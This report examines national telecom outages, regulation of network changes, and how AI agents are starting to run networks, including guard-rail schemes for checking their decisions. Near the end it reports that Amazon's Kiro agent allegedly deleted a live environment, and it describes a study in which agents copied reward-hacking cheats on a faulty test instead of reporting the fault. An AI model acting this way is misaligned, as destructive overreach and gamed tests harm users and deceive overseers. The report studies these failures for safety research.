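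Ofcom fined BT £17.5 million, after a 30% reduction because the company admitted its failings and settled. Ofcom had received no confirmed reports of serious harm. Unusually, it penalised BT's preparation as well as the result. It found that BT had inadequate warning systems, no good procedure for judging how serious the problem was, and a backup too small for the demand. British law requires operators to take appropriate measures to prevent and limit failures, and this general duty let Ofcom penalise poor engineering without a specific rule about backup platforms.

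### Verizon's unexplained outage

Verizon's mobile network failed in much of the United States on 14 January 2026. The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Seeks Information* (2026) says the outage lasted at least ten hours and affected millions of customers, many of whom could not call or text. Many phones displayed "SOS", which normally means a phone has lost its own network but may be able to make emergency calls through another. One Verizon customer reportedly could not reach 911 and had to rely on a customer of another carrier.

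Verizon blamed a software issue and offered affected customers a $20 credit. That explanation would also fit O2's expired certificate and the race condition at AWS, so other operators can't use it to decide what to check in their own networks. Without a fuller account, nobody outside the company can tell whether Verizon had a common-mode failure, a cascade or a single point of failure.

The FCC opened a docket, a public file for evidence, two weeks after the outage and accepted comments until 16 March. It asked whether phones in SOS mode could reach 911, how many emergency calls failed, and whether Verizon had warned emergency call centres in time. It also asked whether the calls that got through included the caller's number and location. It did not ask what Verizon had changed beforehand, who had checked the change or why the fault spread.

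American operators report the causes of large outages to the FCC in confidential filings, and members of the public can describe only the effects. The public record on Verizon may therefore end up with hundreds of accounts of failed calls but no explanation of what caused them.

The FCC does not appear to have published any findings by early December 2026, almost eleven months after the outage. The agency took about four months to report on T-Mobile's 2020 outage and about five to report on AT&T's in 2024. Verizon had another outage on 8 August 2026. Stimson (2026), in *Verizon suffers outage in 'some parts of the US'*, reported more than 12,000 complaints on Downdetector. There is no evidence that Verizon's two outages were connected.

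### Which rules are binding

The next table separates rules about the consequences of an outage from rules about how operators make changes. The first four rows concern consequences.

| Subject | Binding | Advice or proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting outages | United States, Canada, Australia, United Kingdom | |
| Carrying emergency calls | United States, Australia, United Kingdom | |
| Using a rival's network | Emergency calls in Australia; disasters in the United States | Ordinary calls and texts in Australia |
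| Compensation | South Korea, through customer terms | Automatic payments in Australia |
| Testing changes | Cloud and data-centre companies in the European Union | Telephone operators in the United States and Canada |
| Review by a colleague | No specific rule in these cases | United States |
| Staged rollouts | No specific rule in these cases | Mostly companies' own practice |
| Separate networks for repair or monitoring | Monitoring of American 911 networks | Canada, United Kingdom |

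Reporting rules are the easiest to enforce. American and Canadian operators must notify their regulators within two hours of discovering a large outage. Australia has gone further by making some of the information public. ACMA's *Action on telco consumer protections* (2026), for January to March, describes a new requirement for operators to publish registers, in a consistent format, of major and significant local outages that ended on or after 31 March 2026. After a few years, researchers could use the registers to make a first estimate of how often faults spread nationally instead of staying local.

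Compensation rules can fail to cover the outages that prompted them. South Korean operators had promised compensation only after three hours without service, and KT's outage lasted 89 minutes. In 2022 the operators reduced the threshold to two hours, so KT would still owe nothing for an identical outage.

Roaming is the most disputed of the Australian proposals. The Senate committee wants customers to be able to make ordinary calls and send texts through another operator's network when their own is down. *Senate report demands Triple Zero overhaul* (Crosby, 2026) says the Greens, Labor and the Coalition supported the committee's report, but The Point reports that Labor senators opposed the roaming recommendation and Coalition senators wanted to wait for the competition regulator to finish an inquiry.

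The engineering objection to roaming is that it can turn one operator's outage into a cascade. If an operator with half the market fails and its customers split equally between two rivals with a quarter each, each rival then has twice as many customers. Limiting the scheme to calls and texts, as the committee proposes, would help because these use far less capacity than video, but the rivals would still have to register millions of the failed operator's phones at once. Canada's roaming agreement does not by itself show that phones would switch networks, and Xona Partners advised Rogers to test emergency roaming under the conditions of July 2022, when the towers were working but the core network was not.

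The rules on how to make network changes are mostly advisory. The FCC found many missing safeguards at AT&T, then published a notice that "encourages" operators to adopt better practices. Xona Partners, a consultancy, recommended that Rogers test configuration changes more widely and run more varied drills, but its recommendations are not binding unless the regulator adopts them. Telstra has introduced more laboratory tests of network changes and promised to review its other critical functions and how it handles suppliers' warnings. These steps are sensible, but ACMA probably could not penalise Telstra just for dropping one of them.

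One exception is a European Union regulation from October 2024, which requires cloud providers, data centres and several other kinds of digital company to follow a procedure for changing software, hardware and configuration. They must document each change and, depending on its risk, test it first. In an emergency they may depart from the procedure but must record why. The regulation therefore covers the kind of configuration change that Cloudflare used to exempt from staging. It does not apply to telephone operators, which have more general security duties.

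American companies that deliver calls directly to 911 centres must certify every year that they have taken reasonable measures to provide separate circuits, backup power and separate paths for monitoring data. The requirement is close to a rule against common-mode failure, but it covers only the last part of an emergency call's route and would not have stopped AT&T's core network from disconnecting every phone.

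A regulator can also impose a rule on one company after a failure. In 2025 ACMA penalised Telstra only A$18,780, the maximum available, over a disruption to the emergency service for people with hearing or speech impairments (ACMA, *Telstra penalised for disruption to emergency call support service*, 2025). The Nightly's *Telstra penalised for disruption to emergency call service* reports that Telstra also gave a court-enforceable undertaking to improve the relevant change management. The undertaking matters more than the penalty, but it did not cover the timing system that failed a year later.

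The FCC used the same method with AT&T, which in August 2024 paid $950,000 and accepted a compliance plan over a 911 failure in four states in 2023. A contractor's technician had accidentally disabled part of the network during testing. This case was separate from the national outage of February 2024.

Australia seems to be moving slowly towards binding rules on system changes. ACMA's *Action on telco consumer protections* (2026), for October to December 2025, describes a formal direction requiring Optus to hand over information about its testing before system changes. The direction does not require Optus to improve that testing. Critical Comms' *Triple Zero Custodian Bill passes, as Senate inquiry looms* reports that the government also promised to force operators to test emergency calls during upgrades. Such a test could have revealed the locked Optus gateway within minutes if the test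 phone had used that gateway. CNA's *Australia vows to bolster resilience of telco networks after Singtel-owned Optus outage* (2026) reports that the government pledged to strengthen networks after Optus had a 76-minute outage in three states on 11 September 2026.

Consumer groups want a legal minimum for reliability. In Davis (2026), *Telstra outage sparks call for enforceable reliability standards*, Carol Bennett of the Australian Communications Consumer Action Network argues that operators need enforceable standards for how they resource and govern critical systems. The Senate committee also recommended a minimum standard for performance and reliability.

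A better standard would also limit the share of customers who may lose service at once, because average availability doesn't distinguish a total outage from scattered ones. An operator that loses its whole network for 12 hours once in ten years has an average availability of 99.986%. An operator whose customers each lose six minutes a month, at different times, has the same average. The scattered outages are a nuisance, but the total outage can leave a country without emergency calls.

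### Broken procedures and the reasons for them

Lorin Hochstein's criticism of Schott's review of Optus applies to many official reports. Investigators compare what staff did with the written procedure and name the difference as the cause. Unless they also ask why what staff did looked sensible at the time, telling staff to follow the procedure may change little, because the next group will face the same deadlines, unclear instructions and false alarms.

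Knowing the outcome makes this question harder to take seriously. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff described an obscure nineteenth-century war to people and told some of them how it had ended. Those who knew an outcome judged it more likely than those who did not, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know. An investigator who knows that the sixteenth firewall upgrade failed will probably think the warning signs were clearer that night than they really were.

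Schott blamed carelessness but, according to The Point, also criticised managers, finding a "lack of risk management" in Optus Networks. The World Socialist Web Site (2025), a partisan outlet, therefore oversimplifies when it objects that Optus had commissioned a review whose conclusion matched its chief executive's first explanation, human error. But Schott's explanation still needs evidence that carelessness was the cause. Examining the 15 successful upgrades would be one test. If staff had skipped the same checks on those, the shortcuts were normal practice, and their managers had probably come to rely on them.

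Other reports better explain the operators' decisions. Xona Partners explained why a dangerous change at Rogers had looked safe, and Technology Audit Partners explained why Telstra had thought it could skip a software update. The FCC found that nobody at AT&T had reviewed the faulty configuration, but did not publicly explain why.

Regulators still have a strong case for accountability. People who need an ambulance cannot switch to an operator with better change management, and they bear the harm if their operator has cut costs. O'Loughlin called emergency access "a fundamental legal obligation". A fine for failed calls does not require proof that any particular engineer was careless, and it falls on the company that sets the budgets and deadlines. If operators faced no consequences for failures with understandable causes, they could keep accepting risks that fall mainly on other people.

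Prosecution can also make it harder to learn from a failure. Engineers who expect a lawsuit have good reason to say little to investigators, and both ACMA and Optus declined to comment further once the 2025 case reached court. However, a trial may force Optus to release documents it would never have published voluntarily.

International aviation rules deal with this conflict by making the prevention of future accidents the only purpose of an accident investigation and requiring any proceeding to assign blame to be separate. A telephone regulator, by contrast, often both investigates an outage and decides the penalty. A separate investigator for network outages would let engineers explain their decisions more freely while regulators kept fining companies for failed emergency calls.

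### What the law says about AI that runs networks

Most telecommunications law applies regardless of who or what makes a change. An Australian operator would have the same duty to carry emergency calls if an AI system locked a gateway and blocked them. The FCC's reporting rules also apply whether an employee or a program caused the outage. An operator therefore can't escape these duties by handing the work to an AI agent, but the rules don't specify how to supervise one.

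The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is intended as a "safety component" in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure. The definition of that infrastructure includes public telephone networks, cloud services, data centres and DNS providers.

It is much less clear whether an AI agent that configures routers is a safety component. An explanatory passage in the Act describes safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people but are not needed for the infrastructure to function, such as a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. An agent that routinely changes routes is part of running the network, so on this narrower reading, which companies have an interest in, it would fall outside the high-risk category. But the Act's formal definition also includes components whose failure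 endangers health or safety, and an agent that can disable a country's emergency calls might well meet that definition.

If the system is high-risk, its provider must design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The operator must assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority, and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. Those logs would be useful to investigators, as the American dispute over L3Harris's logs shows.

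The oversight duty does not require a person to approve each change. The Act requires confirmation by two people for certain uses of biometric identification, but not for infrastructure. A stop button alone would do little against a fault like KT's, which spread nationwide in less than a minute. To prevent such a failure, a person or an independent program would have to check the change before the agent applied it.

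The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the European Parliament and the Council both backed a new date of 2 December 2027 for these systems. On that timetable, operators have a year before the oversight duty begins. Systems already in use by then will generally be exempt unless their designs change significantly, so an operator that installs an agent early could run it for years under the older rules. Other parts of the Act already apply, including duties for companies that provide general-purpose AI models, but they do not regulate how an operator changes its network.

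South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, lists energy, drinking water and transport among the areas where AI has a high impact, but not telephone networks.

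## What AI agents do on networks today

The law mostly leaves operators to decide how to supervise AI agents, so the harm an agent could do depends on what each operator lets it change. Company announcements don't always make this clear, because one company may call a project a "proof of concept" while another calls the same project a "deployment". Public evidence suggests that agents can read much of a live network and change a few narrow parts of it. There is little sign yet that they can change the core, which every customer depends on, on their own.

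### Six levels of autonomy

The industry grades its progress on a scale drawn up by TM Forum, an association of operators and their suppliers. TM Forum's *Level 4 industry blueprint* (2024) divides running a network into five activities: setting goals, noticing what is happening, analysing why, deciding what to do and doing it. The level depends on whether people or software carry out each activity.

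| Level | Software alone | People and software | People alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, manual | | | All five |
| 1, assisted | | Noticing, doing | Analysing, deciding, setting goals |
| 2, partial | Doing | Noticing, analysing | Deciding, setting goals |
| 3, conditional | Noticing, doing | Analysing, deciding | Setting goals |
| 4, high | Noticing, analysing, deciding, doing | Setting goals | |
| 5, full | All five | | |

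Level 4 is the first level at which software can choose and apply a change without anyone's approval. For example, a person might ask for delays on a service to stay below a certain limit, and the software works out which settings to change. TM Forum's Level 4 design for repairing faults still requires manual review of certain remote repairs, and it sets a target of handling at least 90% of case types automatically.

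An operator earns a level for one kind of work in one part of its network, such as managing faults in the radio network. Only Level 5 covers all work across the whole network. An operator can therefore announce Level 4 while its staff still approve most changes elsewhere. Telecoms Tech News (2026) reports that TM Forum announced 40 validations for 17 operators in June 2026, but that most operators are between Levels 2 and 3 overall. About 81% of operators want to reach Level 4 or above by 2030, but many will probably miss that target. In a TM Forum survey, only 21% had reached Level 3 overall, up from 19% a year earlier. The research firm TeckNexus tracks 50 operators and found none that had stopped using people to review exceptional cases.

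The scale has a serious gap as a guide to risk because it records who makes a decision but not how far the effects can spread. Software that adjusts a single radio mast and software that changes routes in a national core network could both be at Level 4, although the second could cut off the whole country.

### What operators have let agents change

NBN Co, which runs Australia's national broadband network, offers one of the clearer examples of an agent in regular use. In June 2026 it earned the country's first Level 4 validation, for software that protects its fixed wireless service from atmospheric ducting, a weather condition that bends radio signals and causes interference. According to Ericsson (2026), which supplied the system, an agent predicts the loss of quality, finds the cause, chooses and carries out a remedy, and can automatically reverse it. Ericsson says no person takes part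 "in the standard operational flow", but does not define what falls outside that flow or list the settings the agent can alter. The service covers 800,000 homes and businesses, which roughly limits how many a bad decision could directly harm.

Telstra's best-known example is a trial. Telstra (2026) announced in March that an agent had detected an unplanned hardware outage in its live telco cloud, the data-centre computers that run network software, and had moved critical applications to healthy machines in minutes instead of hours. According to Red Hat, one of the suppliers, the agent chose the remedy and triggered Ansible, a conventional automation tool, to carry it out. Ansible limited the agent to actions allowed by its role and company policy, and kept a record of each one. The agent could change where applications ran, but none of the companies claims that it could alter routes, clocks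 or the registration of phones.

Telstra calls this a proof of concept, but Dell, another supplier, calls it a deployment. Telstra's term seems right, because Red Hat describes regular use only as a future scenario. The companies do not report how many times the agent ran or whether it ever chose a bad remedy.

Moving an application to another machine helps when the first machine is broken. In Telstra's national outage four months later, in July, the wrong date had reached machines in several cities, so the second machine might have had the same wrong date. The trial did not test recovery from this kind of common-mode failure.

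Verizon has automated far more changes, but mostly without language models. IT Brief UK reports that the American operator's closed-loop platforms, which repeatedly measure and adjust the network, made more than 70 million configuration changes in 2025, or more than two per second. Reviewing each change for one minute would take about 650 full-time reviewers. If even one change in ten million were dangerous, the platforms would make seven dangerous changes a year.

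Verizon is now adding language models. Fierce Network's *Verizon* reports that the company gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to its 33,000 technology staff in January, and that a tool called WatchTower cut the repair time for a simulated outage in midtown Manhattan from hours to seconds. IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *TM Forum's DTW Ignite 2026* (2026) reports that Verizon already applies AI agents to planned configuration changes across 60,000 radio sites. That would be a more important step, but the post is weak evidence for it because it summarizes other reports and was researched partly with an AI search tool.

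Two announcements go further than any of these projects. The same blog reports that in June Ericsson extended its automation platform from the radio network to the core, where a mistake could affect many more people. In November, RCR Wireless News' *Ericsson and Telstra put intent and knowledge at the center* (2026) described a collaboration on systems that would plan, validate and carry out network changes. Neither announcement shows that an agent is changing a national core network unsupervised.

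Outside observers mostly describe slow progress. Lam (2026), in *Lessons from DTW Ignite 2026 that will change the rules for OSS*, finds that many operators have AI trials that look good in controlled conditions but cannot move to live networks. The editor of Agile Telco (2026), a trade magazine generally enthusiastic about the technology, writes that few operators are ready to trust their systems exclusively to agents. In RCR Wireless News' *The Agentic Network* (2026), Philippe Ensarguet of the French operator Orange proposes that agents first assist people, then recommend actions, then act within set boundaries, and only later coordinate work across several parts of the network. Operators have a commercial reason to move faster than that, and Pearce (2026), in *Autonomous networks are one thing*, notes that they are pressing ahead while the newest AI models expose new security risks.

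### How an agent arrives at a change

Conventional automation follows rules that an engineer wrote in advance, while an agent works out what to do in each case, usually in a loop of six steps. Suppose a link between two routers starts losing packets.

| Step | Fixed automation | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Gather evidence | Reads the count of lost packets | Chooses what to read, such as alarms, logs and recent changes |
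| Form a hypothesis | None, because the rule's author assumed a cause | Suggests a cause, such as a wrong setting from last night's upgrade |
| Propose a change | Always moves traffic to the backup link | Writes a change for this particular fault |
| Validate | Engineers tested the rule before installing it | A person or another program has to check the new change |
| Apply | Runs a fixed command | Runs its own commands or asks an approved tool to act |
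| Confirm | Reads the same count again | Chooses what to measure, and may start the loop again |

Engineers can't list in advance everything an agent with wide permissions might do, as they can for a fixed rule, because the agent's actions depend on the evidence it collects and on the language model's output, which can vary even when the evidence is the same. Operators want agents largely because they aren't limited to a predefined list of actions. In Constellation Research's *Verizon aims for autonomous network*, Verizon's technology chief, Yago Tenorio, describes the aim as a network that can respond to situations "for which it was never programmed".

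Engineers can read fixed rules in advance, but this helps only if they do. The limit that disconnected 90 Optus routers in 2023 was a fixed rule that the network team did not know about. Reading each rule separately may not be enough, since an unlucky interaction between programs caused the AWS outage of October 2025. Still, an engineer who tests a fixed rule can expect the same response to the same input next time, whereas with an agent, validation has to be repeated for every new change.

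Swisscom, the largest Swiss operator, and Cisco tried to automate that validation. *Driving autonomous network operations* (Carofiglio, d'Souza and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-month proof of concept based on a Swisscom outage. A routine routing change had passed the company's laboratory tests, but engineers had left out a metric, a number that routers use to compare routes. Packets began to loop, and customers lost service.

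Cisco built a digital copy of the network from Swisscom's records and gave several agents the same change to assess. One agent looked up which devices and services depended on the routers involved. Another designed tests for the risks the first had identified. A third took a snapshot of the copy, added the proposed configuration and ran the tests, using conventional software to check the routing mathematically. The change failed the tests at first but passed after a correction based on the test report. The agents altered only the copy, and engineers would make any change to the live network.

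This is a promising use of agents, because a mistaken test does much less harm than a mistaken change. But Cisco and Swisscom already knew that this change was bad and why. One recreated outage does not show how many unfamiliar faults the system would find or how many good changes it would reject. The system also needs an accurate copy of the network, and at Telstra the records left out the change that later caused the outage.

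The last step, confirmation, has a similar weakness. If an agent had upgraded the Optus firewall in September 2025 and then tested ordinary calls, it would have found them working and closed the job while emergency calls were failing.

### Six failures and six successes

How an agent applies a change also matters. In *ANI-Gamut*, Bracciale, Loreti and colleagues (2026) gave one AI model the same tasks through different interfaces to see which made it more reliable. The group, from the University of Rome Tor Vergata and Nokia, built a software imitation of a network with 11 routers and 12 other machines. They filled it with existing customers' services, such as tunnels and firewall rules, so that a careless change could break something. The agent had the same instructions, view of the network and maximum number of steps each time.

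| Interface | What the agent could do | Add a service | Change a customer's sites | Add a service during network faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw command access | Type any command on a router | 4 of 20 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 4 |
| Approved commands | Type only configuration commands, and restore a saved copy | 7 of 20 | Not reported | 2 of 4 |
| Approved commands with a blocklist | The same, except for certain destructive commands | 11 of 20 | Not reported | 1 of 4 |
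| Service request | State the service wanted, and leave the commands to other software | Not reported | 6 of 6 | 4 of 4 |

The clearest result came from a task in which the agent had to add two sites, move two and remove one for a customer with 25 sites. With raw command access, it set up about 85% of the required connections in every run but never finished within the 40-step limit. With the service-request interface, it finished in three steps and processed about a ninth as much text. Software behind that interface turned each request into commands for all the routers involved, checked the result and undid all the changes if any part failed.

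Luck is an unlikely explanation. If the two interfaces were equally good, each of the six pairs of runs would be as likely to favour one as the other. The chance that all six would favour the same one is

2 × (1/2)⁶ ≈ 3.1%

Six pairs are too few to measure how large the advantage is, though, and the step limit may have made raw access look worse than it is. With the service-request interface, the agent also only had to choose the right request and fill it in, because engineers had already written and tested the procedure for setting up a service. Bracciale and colleagues acknowledge that their pilot cannot separate the effect of this engineering from the interface's other advantages.

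Combining an agent with fixed automation may be more useful to an operator than either alone. The agent interprets what someone wants, and the fixed automation carries out changes that would be dangerous if left half-finished. But the agent can't request anything the interface's designers left out, which could include the repair that an unusual outage needs.

Better tools for reading the network can also help an agent. Bracciale and colleagues cite OperAID, an experiment in which an agent tried to repair faults in a 5G core network. Extra read-only tools raised its success rate from 11% to 61%. Such tools are among the safest improvements an operator can make because they don't expand what the agent can change.

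The agent damaged no existing customer's service in any of the runs, even with raw command access. But the table includes only 30 runs with raw access, and by the formula used for the Optus firewalls, the rate of damage could still be as high as nearly 10% after 30 clean runs. Bracciale and colleagues suggest that an operator would need a rate of about 1 in 100,000, which would take about 300,000 clean runs to show with 95% confidence.

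The network's design probably prevented much of the damage. Each customer had a separate routing table, so a mistake in one could not easily reach another. The routes were also fixed, and there was no routing protocol to carry one router's error across the country, as one did at Rogers and KT. The experiment is good evidence about whether agents finish their work, but it hardly tests whether they could cause a national outage. Next, Bracciale and colleagues plan to study services where customers share something that a careless command could break, such as a set of firewall rules.

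### Matching the check to the danger

People cannot closely examine each of the millions of changes made every year. *Criticality-Based Guard Rail Validation for AI Agent Decisions in Autonomous Telecom Networks* (Sharma, July 2026) proposes sorting an agent's decisions by danger and checking the most dangerous ones most thoroughly. Sharma, who works at Ericsson, would place software between the agent and the network to intercept every decision and score it on six factors.

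Sharma's example is an agent that proposes switching off an idle radio cell to save energy but has not identified it as the area's only source of emergency coverage. The last column below applies the same scoring to KT's router change in Busan, as if an agent had made it.

| Factor | Points | Weight | Emergency cell | KT router |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment affected | 1 (one element) to 4 (whole network) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
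| Type of action | 0 (read) to 4 (shut down) | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Service | 1 (simple sensors) to 4 (emergency) | 1.5 | 6 | 3 |
| Agent's independence | 0 (advises) to 2 (acts alone) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Difficulty of undoing | 0 (immediate) to 2 (impossible) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Recent behaviour | 0 (normal) to 2 (suspicious pattern) | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted total | Up to 21 | | 13 | 8 |

A decision that scores below 5 goes ahead, and the software only records it. At 5 or above, the software checks that the new value is within a safe range. At 9 or above, an independent program called a validator must also approve the decision. At 13 or above, normally two of three validators must approve, but all three must if the decision affects emergency service. In the example, one validator approves the shutdown because the cell has no traffic. The other two reject it because the area would lose emergency coverage,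 so the software blocks the decision.

The example scores 13, the lowest total that requires three validators. If the operator had listed the agent as supervised instead of fully independent, the total would be 12 and one validator would decide. If that validator had been the one that looked only at traffic, the cell would have shut down. Sharma acknowledges that small changes in the weights can move a decision from one grade to another.

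A bigger problem is that the KT change would pass. It scores 8, so it would get only the range check, which looks for numbers outside a safe range and would not catch a missing "exit" command. The check also passes any decision for which the operator has not defined a range. The score is low because it is based on how much equipment an agent alters, and KT's contractor altered one router. A score based on where the effects could spread would be much more useful. In the Swisscom trial, the agent tried to work this out by tracing which services depended on the routers.

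Sharma's rules for missing validators are also inconsistent. In one passage, a dangerous decision goes to a person when no validator is available. In another, a decision that needs one validator can fall back to the range check if no sufficiently different validator exists. The stricter rule is safer, since a network fault could disconnect the validators just when agents are making urgent repairs. For very fast decisions, Sharma proposes only range checks beforehand and a search for suspicious patterns afterwards.

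Nobody has yet tested the scheme on a network. Sharma matches its defences to six known kinds of attack and works through the example of the emergency cell, but states that there is no empirical evaluation, so we don't know how often the scheme would stop a dangerous change or block a good one. Sharma recommends that operators first let it record its decisions without enforcing them. Operators could also run it on records of past outages, where the right decision is already known.

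### The Kiro dispute

The most disputed case of an agent disrupting live infrastructure is the partial failure of AWS, Amazon's cloud computing service, in December 2025. The Financial Times later reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes, and that Kiro had deleted and recreated an environment, the set of resources in which a piece of software runs.

Amazon rejected this explanation and blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or manual action. By its account, the disruption affected only Cost Explorer, which helps customers track their spending, in one of the company's 39 regions. Amazon says it received no customer inquiries about the interruption. It also called the newspaper's report of a second incident "entirely false".

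If the Financial Times is right, limiting an agent to the correct system is not enough. An agent may have good reason to change an environment but not to delete it, so an operator should grant those permissions separately and require approval for deletion. A service-request interface could leave out deletion altogether.

According to Amazon, the mistake came earlier, when someone gave a role more access than it should have had. The remedy is to give every user and tool only the access it needs, and to check those permissions before an agent starts work. This would protect against careless people as well as faulty agents.

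Both accounts could be true, because the permissions determined what Kiro could do and Kiro chose what to do within them. Amazon's statement does not describe what the agent did. Its comparison with other tools is fair in that a person with the same access could have caused the same damage. But the danger of excessive access also depends on how likely its holder is to misuse it, and an engineer asked to fix a small problem might be much less likely to delete the whole environment. Neither account gives enough evidence to compare how likely Kiro and an engineer would be to do this.

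Amazon afterwards required peer review for access to live systems. Such reviews missed the error at KT and the missing step at Optus, but a proposal to delete an environment should be easier to notice than a word missing from a script. According to Amazon, the damage stayed within one region, so the division into regions limited it even though the permissions had failed to prevent it.

### No national outage attributed to an agent

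As of early December 2026, no regulator or operator appears to have officially blamed an AI agent for a nationwide telephone outage. Investigators traced the failures at KT, Rogers, Optus, AT&T and Telstra to human mistakes and conventional equipment. Verizon's January 2026 outage remains unexplained, but there is no public evidence that an agent was involved.

This record is little evidence of how safe agents are. An agent that can only move applications between machines or adjust fixed wireless masts has had few opportunities to stop a national network. Regulators could also miss an agent's part in an outage if they do not ask what changed beforehand. The FCC did not ask this in its questions about Verizon.

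## Would AI agents make failures more correlated?

Without a national outage to study, the case that agents would make one more likely rests on indirect evidence.

Suppose 20 regional teams set up the same new feature, and each has a 1% chance of a mistake that stops its region. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that two or more regions fail is about 1.7%, and the chance that all 20 fail is negligible. Now suppose 20 copies of one agent do the work and always make the same mistakes. Each region still has a 1% chance of failing, but they all fail together, so the chance of a national outage is also 1%. The average number of failed regions is the same in both cases.

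Real agents would fall somewhere in between. The argument that they would make national failures more likely has four premises:

1. Operators will rely on a few models and platforms.
2. Copies of one model, and even different models, tend to make the same mistakes.
3. The checks on agents will share their blind spots or fail to keep pace with them.
4. Agents will have enough authority for one error to matter nationally.

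An operator's network can fail in this way if the operator uses one model throughout. If its rivals use the same model, their networks may fail too, which could leave emergency callers with no other network to switch to.

### Shared models and shared suppliers

AT&T has released OTel 2.0, a language model for telecommunications that anyone can download and adapt. Powell describes it in *AT&T’s OTel 2.0 is now live* as a version of Google's Gemma 4 trained further on 400 billion tokens, or short pieces of text, about telecommunications. The GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, supplied about 15 billion tokens from the documents of seven standards bodies. The model's intended uses include troubleshooting and configuring networks.

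The model is part of a wider project that the GSMA calls a "shared foundation" for the industry. Converge Digest lists China Mobile, Deutsche Telekom, Telefónica and Vodafone among the participants. Red Hat, which helped build OTel 2.0, reports more than 5 million downloads. There are far fewer operators than that, so most of these downloads must be repeats or experiments.

There are also signs that operators are using a variety of models. GSMA Intelligence's *AT&T charts a new course with OTel 2.0* reports that some have chosen models from OpenAI and Anthropic. AT&T itself uses several open models, and its software sends each request to whichever offers the best value. AT&T processes 45 billion tokens a day and says this approach has cut the cost of running its models by up to 90%. However, it provides no backup, because only one model handles each request.

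Only 16% of the telecom industry's generative AI deployments involve network operations so far, according to RCR Wireless' *GSMA launches Open Telco AI initiative for telco-grade AI at MWC 2026*.

Operators also share suppliers already. Five companies earned 96% of global radio network equipment revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Fierce Network's *RAN market growth continues in 2Q 2026, says Dell’Oro Group*. Concentration in this market reached a ten-year high in 2025 (IEEE ComSoc, 2026). In 2018, an expired Ericsson certificate showed the danger of sharing a supplier when it stopped networks in several countries on the same day.

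A shared model would still add a new kind of dependence. A fault in Ericsson's software affects only Ericsson's equipment, so an operator that also buys from Nokia has some protection. An agent that configures both companies' equipment could make the same mistake on both.

But unlike a certificate, a shared model need not fail everywhere at the same moment. An agent makes a mistake while doing a particular job, and two operators will usually do that job on different days. The main exception is a model that operators reach over the Internet, because its provider can change it for every customer at once. A downloaded model such as OTel 2.0 changes only when the operator installs a new version.

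### Different models, same wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, it measured how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions they both got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
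|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models made more similar errors if they came from the same company or had the same basic design. Accurate models also tended to share errors, even when they came from different companies. Some of this overlap probably comes from the questions, since one wrong answer is often more tempting than the rest.

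Two accurate models will agree often simply because both are usually right. If each is right 90% of the time, then by chance they will be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure of the form

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

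If the two models in this example match on 91% of questions, their similarity is 0.5, on a scale where independent models score 0 and identical models score 1. The full version of the measure also uses the probability each model gives to each answer, and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with others in its band from different developers. Similarity rose with accuracy. They tested only multiple-choice questions.

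Newer studies mostly find shared errors too, but the amount varies greatly with the task. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, with 0.74 for Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), which used 62 other tasks, the correlation between Claude and Gemini was only 0.12, while a group of other leading models averaged 0.90. An operator therefore can't assume that two models that make different errors on one kind of task will do so on another. None of these studies tested changes to routers.

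The closest evidence from engineering is *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026), which repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI coding agents in place of human programmers. It kept the original specification and test procedure. Of the 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language tried, 48 produced an acceptable program, and 27 of those programs never failed.

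At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. Many of the programs contained the same geometric error. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they used the circle that passes through all three, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them. This kind of error appeared in all three programming languages and in programs written by agents from several companies.

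The agents' programs failed together nearly four times as often as programs that failed independently would, and the students' programs in the original experiment nearly ten times as often. The two experiments differ too much for a precise comparison, but they give no reason to think agents share more errors than people do.

### Agents that copy one another

In these experiments, each model or agent worked alone. An operator's agents would probably share logs, notes and records of earlier changes, which could make their errors more alike.

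*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that tested whether cheating spreads this way. Each agent had to write a program, but one of the visible tests was wrong, so every correct program failed it. The rules required agents to report such a problem. An agent could cheat by writing code that gave the wrong answer the test expected.

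| What the agent could see | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates' work | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A cheat that the automatic test had accepted | 94% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

The reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but the rejected ones stayed in the shared record, where other agents could copy them. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. After three rounds, 12% of agents were cheating when honest agents posted warnings, compared with 30% without warnings.

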